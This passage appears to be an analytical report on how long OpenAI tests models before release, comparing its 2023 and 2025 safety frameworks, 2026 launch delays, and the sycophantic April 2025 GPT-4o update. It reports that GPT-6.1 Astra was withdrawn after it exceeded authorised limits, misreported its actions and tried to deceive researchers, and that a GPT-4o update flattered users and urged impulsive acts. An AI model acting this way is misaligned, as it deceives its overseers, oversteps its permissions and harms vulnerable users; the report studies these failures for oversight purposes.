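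The group must also try to disrupt the company's work as little as possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls a pause in development or release a last resort, though it may be necessary.

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. In September 2024, four days after releasing o1-preview, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

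The board can therefore extend testing, but only if it learns of a problem in time. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to give the board documentation without being asked. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it request reports, which may amount to the same thing in practice. But OpenAI can launch a model without first getting the committee's approval.

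A chief executive normally has the last word on a product, but this makes the same person responsible for both the launch date and the testing. He can avoid delaying a launch for another fortnight of tests by accepting a little more risk. When GPT-4o's testers warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse their results, the group could have recommended a delay, but the company's leaders could still have launched on 13 May.

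### What changed between the two versions

OpenAI published the second version four days after the Financial Times reported that testers had "just days," and one day before it released o3. Several of the changes affect how long testing is likely to take.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing time | None | None |
| When staff must test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each release that the rules cover, and during development if OpenAI expects a severe risk |
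| Regular reports | Monthly, to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders and board | One for each model that the rules cover |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tested for each kind of misuse | Tested where attackers could fine-tune the model, for example if OpenAI publishes its parameters |
| Limit for release | Medium risk after safeguards | High capability allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
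| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled outside the framework |
| Rival's release of a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards, on conditions |

(Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms that make better use of it.)

The 2023 schedule set how often staff should test and report, but not how long the tests should last. Still, reviewers would have seen a model's progress in monthly reports long before launch, so they would have depended less on a final week of tests. The 2025 version ties the reports more closely to releases, so a launch date is more likely to limit the time for review.

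OpenAI's 2023 release limit already applied after safeguards, so the company could have released a dangerous model if it had judged that its protections reduced the risk to medium. The later change to the limit is therefore smaller than it looks in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, where Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections.

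Testing time depends partly on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new framework's structure makes more sense than the old one's, but its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. A company that must be 99 percent sure of its safeguards needs to test them for longer than one that must be fairly confident, and OpenAI's wording would allow either.

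OpenAI also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. Steven Adler was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but he complained, with good reason, that it hadn't announced this change clearly. In its twelve-item list of changes, OpenAI never states plainly that it will fine-tune fewer models for its tests. Skipping this fine-tuning can save a lot of time before a launch.

### Automated tests and a faster schedule

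OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company relies more on automated tests because reasoning methods let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests have to keep up. Experts still do in-depth checks to confirm that the automated tests measure the right things.

Every model that the rules cover must go through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest that the model is dangerous. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action. A model can therefore pass the procedure without any expert or outside group testing it for catastrophic risks. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such evaluators are "available and feasible." In 2023 it had promised independent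 audits of its test results, at intervals that the Safety Advisory Group would set.

Automated tests may underestimate what a new kind of model can do, as METR's first runs of o1-preview did. The group can ask for a deep dive if it suspects this, but it might not notice the problem, and leaders would still have to agree to wait.

OpenAI also accepts in the framework that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. That is a reason to leave a wide margin below the danger threshold when testing has been short. Staff must take the uncertainty into account, but the framework doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

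### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Persuasion tests, such as the GPT-4o study with its follow-up survey, are among the slowest that OpenAI has run. OpenAI removed tests that could delay a launch when it dropped persuasion from the framework. Persuasion was also the category in which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit.

OpenAI gave a different reason. It now reserves the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

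Investigations of misuse happen after a release, so the change moves some of the work to after the launch. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments.

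An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. The dispute over GPT-4o supports his view, since OpenAI and one of its researchers couldn't agree on what the later tests showed. But in 2023 OpenAI had written that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. The difficulty of measuring persuasion doesn't reduce that danger, and is a reason to improve the tests.

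### If a rival releases first

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own caution would then do less good, because people could already get the dangerous abilities elsewhere.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

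Critics gave little weight to the conditions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure drove the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, warned that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, welcomed the openness but worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their models came closer to posing them.

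The critics are right that the clause makes a commitment depend on what competitors do, and that OpenAI itself would decide when the clause applies. But the duty to announce any change is a real check, because OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it had lowered its standards. The clause covers safeguards and doesn't mention testing, but it could still shorten the time before a release, since weaker safeguards take less time to build and test.

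### Rules from outside the company

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes these as covering safety, security and trust. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models before release, but didn't say for how long. OpenAI technically kept this promise with GPT-4o, because outside red teamers began work in March 2024, although METR and Apollo Research tested the model only after its launch.

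The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these outside rules to include a specific testing period. It gives 20 business days as an example, not a legal minimum, and companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final code appeared in July 2025, after every launch from GPT-4 to o3.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its newer legal duties. When OpenAI announced it, the company said that its practices align with the European code and California's law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document also covers "harmful manipulation," so OpenAI may have to assess some of the persuasive abilities it dropped from the Preparedness Framework.

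California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, sets no testing period. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report their risk assessments when they release a new model, and the state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. If OpenAI's framework promised at least 20 days of testing, California could seek penalties if the company tested for less time, so OpenAI has a reason not to specify a number. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets no minimum and relies mainly on published plans and incident reports.

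### Three releases that moved in 2026

OpenAI releases models every few weeks, but its launch dates can still move. In 2026 it changed its plans for three models, each time for a different reason.

The US government requested the first change. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before releasing it more widely, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the offices responsible for national cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, and the concern was that people could misuse the model.

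Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request was about who could use the model and didn't oblige OpenAI to run more tests. But a limited preview gives testers more time with the launch version before general release, and OpenAI's earlier schedules often lacked that time.

OpenAI's own rules led to the delay of the next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company expanded its testing of safeguards and paused internal work with Astra that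 didn't meet stricter security requirements.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework is stricter than that, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it may have considered a partial pause enough.

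Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test results therefore account for only part of the delay.

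OpenAI slowed down although its main competitor had not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's slowdown is evidence against Marcus's claim that competition decides everything, though investors might also have punished a company for releasing a dangerous hacking tool.

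OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI's posts don't give the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unclear.

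Astra was a severe test of the framework, and OpenAI only partly followed its plan. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, but the company's announcement of 1 September still linked to the 2025 version. The announcement included a section on the safeguards that Critical models need, and OpenAI may have thought this met the condition for continuing development.

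The third and most drastic change came in late September, when OpenAI abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), the company confirmed that internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and accurately reported its actions. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, adds that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

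An update may not behave like the model before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withdrew the next version, GPT-6.1, over failures to stay within scope. Anyone who had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results to shorten the tests of GPT-6.1 could have missed the problem.

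Withdrawing GPT-6.1 was probably easier for OpenAI than delaying GPT-4o would have been. OpenAI had other new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It also had a clear finding to act on and, as far as is known, no live demonstration days away.

### Acting on a bad result and allowing time to find one

Staff complained that testers had too little time to look for problems in GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI delayed Astra and GPT-6.1 in 2026 after its testers had found problems, so these delays don't contradict the earlier complaints.

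OpenAI planned for a bad result with GPT-4o too, by having an earlier version ready to launch instead. The company seems more willing to delay a release because of an alarming finding than because testers want more time. That is understandable, since testers can always use another week. Unfortunately, it also means that shorter testing makes a delay less likely, because a hurried team has less chance of finding a problem that would justify one.

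There are exceptions. Murati reportedly postponed launches for the safety teams before GPT-4o. Altman also delayed the open-weight model in July 2025 without announcing a bad test result, though the case for waiting was unusually strong because OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn that model after release.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes outside scientists on GPT-6.1. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called the halt great news but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He noted that the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

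Barez wanted a way to find out how companies make these decisions. OpenAI's posts on Astra from August and early September explain why it slowed down, but they don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers asked for the delay, whether Altman accepted their advice, or whether the company's leaders acted first.

### Who can ask for more time now

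It is also unclear who inside OpenAI would now warn its leaders that a schedule was too tight. The preparedness team gave that warning for GPT-4o. Under the 2023 framework, this team wrote the monthly reports and could call for an urgent review. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing groups.

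OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed, with research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas are responsible for the work. Specialists may be better at judging how much time the tests in their own field need, but Jain or someone else would still have to notice if the combined schedule left too little time for all the tests.

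OpenAI has begun to add checks well before launch. For Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own protections. If these checks work, the launch date will matter less, because staff will have had to address some of the hardest questions months earlier.

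Outsiders are gaining some influence too. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to work as embedded assessors. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack on Hugging Face foreseeable.

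## Do the testing periods fit OpenAI's claim that gradual release is a safety practice?

OpenAI's testing periods only partly fit the claim. The company has usually described learning from public use as an addition to careful testing, not a replacement for it. It came close to meeting that description with GPT-5's safeguards against biological weapons, which British testers tried to defeat for about three months before the launch. But with ChatGPT's everyday behaviour, it has sometimes exposed users to faults that its own staff had noticed or could have tested for.

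### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's fullest early statement of the policy is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4 came out. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a developer who keeps its systems private until they are extremely powerful gets only one chance to release them safely, whereas releasing weaker systems first lets it make its mistakes while the stakes are low and gives people and governments time to adapt. OpenAI also distrusted planning in the abstract, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

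OpenAI did not present gradual release as a reason to test less. It said that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and that its decisions would require more caution than many users would like. It also said that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits.

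In April 2023, OpenAI repeated its promise to become more cautious and added that later systems might sometimes need longer than GPT-4's six months. It wanted governments and developers to make sure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead." It also argued that laboratory research could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so it planned to release each system gradually to more and more people, with substantial safeguards from the start.

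OpenAI's emphasis had changed by early 2025, when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company explains there that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. The only way to practise for a leap is to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release. If progress is gradual, a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company still describes tests before and after release, and says that stronger systems need additional safety measures, but it doesn't repeat the warning that the work before a release might take longer.

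The company's chief executive restated the policy a year later in *Our principles*. Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, but not its only safety strategy. He expects that developers will sometimes have to solve serious safety problems before going further. In July 2026, after staff had seen unexpected failures while using a long-running model internally, OpenAI said that tests before release are essential and that developers must combine them with close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

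### An addition to testing, or a replacement for it?

These statements could mean that OpenAI tests for every danger it can think of, releases the model, and then learns about other dangers from users. They could also mean that it releases the model sooner because it expects users to reveal faults that longer testing would have found.

If learning from use adds to testing, OpenAI should test a stronger model at least as much as a weaker one, because the stronger model can do more harm and may have new abilities that experience with the older one didn't reveal. Testing could still take fewer days if automation or extra testers made up the difference, so testing effort is a better measure than days. If learning from use replaces testing, effort should shrink as OpenAI gains experience, then grow again when a model nears a danger threshold or something goes badly wrong.

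Both 2023 statements favour the view that gradual release adds to testing before release rather than replacing it. The April statement does so more clearly, since the February statement's argument about low stakes could also justify light testing of weak models. The 2025 statement is harder to classify, because OpenAI lists testing before release among its practices but also treats its caution over GPT-2 as excessive, which gives it a reason to test less. The 2026 statements again favour the view that gradual release adds to testing. OpenAI doesn't say in any of these statements that it will test less because it can learn from users, so evidence that gradual release replaces testing has to come from what OpenAI did.

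The evidence is mixed. Outside testers spent far more hours on GPT-5 than on GPT-4, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before launch, compared with none for GPT-4o. But OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 with attacks written for other models, published no system card for GPT-4.1, and apparently ran some of its o1 tests on a weaker checkpoint. In these cases, gradual release seems more like a replacement for testing before launch than an addition to it.

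OpenAI's record of releases without a catastrophe also doesn't show whether it tested its models for long enough. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. If that is right, OpenAI could have tested them very little and still avoided a catastrophe.

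### The update that flattered its users

The most revealing case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and checked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

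During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update engineers added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

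OpenAI's engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. Users preferred one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of being honest with them. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although staff also checked answers about suicide and health. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI hadn't yet added their work to its launch checks. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, because its own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

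Before each update, experienced employees talk to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check," and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If those three employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before release, and their warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

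OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and released HH. It later called this the wrong decision.

Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode.

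OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days, but the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. Since March, he and other leaders had been getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost the late-March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

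OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was staff judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer one to a good engineering report on a service outage.

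The company does seem to have added tests based on what it learned. It measured sycophancy before it released GPT-5, which did much better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests of mental health conversations with simulated users and a section on cases that real users had flagged.

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that users found a fault within a weekend that had not shown up in the test scores, and that OpenAI then rolled back the release and built a test to check for the fault in future. Critics can reply that OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem before the public did. A few extra days might have been enough to follow up their concerns, for example by writing prompts that invited flattery and comparing the new version's answers with an older version's.

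The critics have the stronger argument, because learning from use also helped cause the fault. OpenAI learned from ratings that people liked being agreed with, then trained its model to agree with them. Users' reactions can quickly reveal what annoys them but are a poor guide to harms they enjoy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted.

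### When would less testing be safe?

A rough formula shows what a company has to do if it wants to test less without causing more harm:

expected harm = p × N × h × t

Here p is the chance that a particular fault gets past the tests, N is the number of people who use the model, h is the average harm the fault does to each of them per day, and t is the number of days before the company fixes it. Less testing raises p. If p doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the company can keep the expected harm the same by giving the model to half as many people at first, or by fixing the fault in half the time.

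It can also keep p and h low by making each model only slightly different from the last, since a small change is less likely to introduce a severe new fault. Limiting access at first reduces N. Monitoring reduces t, but only if the company can withdraw the model or otherwise reverse the damage. The company also needs enough time to apply what it has learned before it releases the next model, or p will be just as high for that release.

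OpenAI's launches met these conditions unevenly. The size of the steps and the time between them varied a great deal.

| Launch | Time since the previous launch | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 months | One network for text, images and sound |
| o1-preview | 4 months | Long reasoning before an answer |
| o1 | 12 weeks | Full version of the preview |
| o3-mini | 8 weeks | Smaller, cheaper reasoning model |
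| GPT-4.5 | 4 weeks | Very large model without long reasoning |
| o3 and o4-mini | 7 weeks | Stronger reasoning, with tools |
| GPT-5 | 16 weeks | A fast model and a thinking model behind one router |

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI could always work this way, because some of its systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. His objection applies well to the o1 models, but less well to GPT-5's thinking model, which outside testers found only modestly stronger than o3. OpenAI can also misjudge how large a change is. It expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there was no such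 thing as a small launch.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 to paying subscribers first, labelled o1-preview a preview, and held back GPT-4o's voice mode for months. But a subscription or a label doesn't protect vulnerable customers. OpenAI came closer to a real limit on early access in September 2026 with its phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The A/B test of HH was stricter still, since few people took part, but it failed because OpenAI measured whether they liked the model and not how it affected them.

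OpenAI did worst on monitoring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in spring 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After GPT-5's launch, a team under Johannes Heidecke analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people. The analysis doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but it does show that OpenAI was able to look for such people and could have started earlier.

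OpenAI can replace a model on its own computers within about a day, but it may not want to. Reverting to a version of GPT-4o older than the March one would have meant giving up improvements that customers valued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

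Some lessons took OpenAI months to apply. It released GPT-5, which flattered people less, about fourteen weeks after withdrawing HH, and needed another eight weeks to improve how ChatGPT dealt with users in distress. If a serious behavioural fault typically takes two to four months to fix, what OpenAI learned from the public use of o3-mini came too late for GPT-4.5, released four weeks later. Staff can block a new jailbreak much faster, and OpenAI was developing its reasoning models separately from GPT-4.5, so it didn't have to apply every lesson from one launch to the next. Still, OpenAI had the least time to learn from its releases when they were most frequent.

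### What the critics say

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, gave a reason to doubt that the company would act on what it learned from gradual release. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about their core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Half a dozen sources told Fortune that OpenAI never gave his team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised for safety, Nolan writes. Leike's team studied the long-term risks of superhuman AI and didn't run launch tests, but a company can't learn much from public use if its safety researchers lack the resources to study what went wrong.

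Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI first gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. Brundage, who took part in discussions about the release, said this was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He denied that anyone had based it on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

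Altman later came to agree with him in part. In 2026, Altman still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI had used GPT-2 as an example of the approach it had abandoned.

Brundage's more important objection was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying that anyone who wanted to delay a release needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers," and that without it the company should keep shipping. Seven weeks after Nolan's article, OpenAI released HH over the objections of testers who felt that something was wrong but had no numbers to support it. The company's later promise to block launches on qualitative evidence directly addresses this criticism, at least for ordinary model behaviour.

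Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that gradual releases could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could get away with it. Gary Marcus similarly called the policy an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation. Chaudhry's claim about other industries goes too far, because drug companies also discover rare side effects after their products go on sale. But they have to complete clinical trials first, so their example supports learning from use only in addition to testing.

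In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi strongly disagrees with several of the document's key assumptions but calls it mostly very good.

### What only real use can reveal

The best argument for gradual release is that some faults are too rare for any team of testers to find. Suppose an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.10 percent. A company would need about 150,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual 5 percent significance level. OpenAI had just over 400 outside red teamers for GPT-5, too few to expect even one such person among them at a rate of 0.07 percent. Among ChatGPT's users, the same change would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

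Real users also behave in ways that testers don't think of. OpenAI has said that even a year before the April update, it didn't see people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as often. Tests in 2023 couldn't have measured how people would use ChatGPT in 2025.

This argument is weaker for known faults. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Krueger's testing was enough to show that a chatbot could be dangerous to someone in distress, although OpenAI may have needed hundreds of millions of users to learn how often this happened.

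OpenAI's defenders also argue that holding models back makes the eventual jump larger. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* sets out the argument that people can prepare better when change is gradual and they have actual AI systems to think about. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the February 2023 statement on the Alignment Forum, reports that many at OpenAI favour slow progress towards powerful AI because it leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

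But longer testing doesn't have to make the jumps larger. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and tests each one for six months instead of one. If it could test several at once, it would still release a model every two months, and the public would get the same small steps five months later.

The delay does have drawbacks. By the time users reported a fault in one model, the company would have finished three newer ones, so it would apply each lesson later. Users would also spend longer with the older model, as ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o while OpenAI worked on GPT-5. These are good reasons not to test every model for six months, but much weaker reasons to give an outside tester one week instead of four.

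### Harm that cannot be undone

Iterative deployment depends on being able to notice mistakes and correct them. In the formula above, a company can make up for weak testing by fixing faults quickly, because the harm stops growing once the fault is gone. But if a single incident does permanent damage, a quick fix can only prevent further incidents.

OpenAI can correct a fault in a model by updating it, but the harm to a user may be irreversible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The journalists don't blame these cases on the few days when HH was in use, and one teenager who died had begun talking to the chatbot about suicide in March. OpenAI's later models handle such conversations better, but they could not help the people who had already died.

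A catastrophe such as an attack with a biological weapon would be worse, and good experience with a model is weak evidence that it can't happen. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 million conversations without an incident, the rate could still be 3 in 100 million. At a hypothetical billion conversations a week, that would allow 30 incidents every week. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because people planning an attack are not a random sample of users and may wait for a better model.

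OpenAI accepts that its policy of gradual release has limits. In the 2025 statement, it says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has helped to make. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

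Some of OpenAI's later decisions fit its claim that gradual release is a safety practice. It treated GPT-5's thinking model as highly capable in biology without waiting for proof, and it delayed its open-weight model because it could not withdraw the model once it was released. In 2026 it slowed work on Astra and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before launch.

However, OpenAI can change course in time only if its tests show that a model has become too dangerous for the usual approach. Testing before release therefore matters most as models approach a threshold, when users' experience with weaker models is least informative. OpenAI said o3 was close to such a threshold in biology, yet some testers reportedly had less than a week with it.
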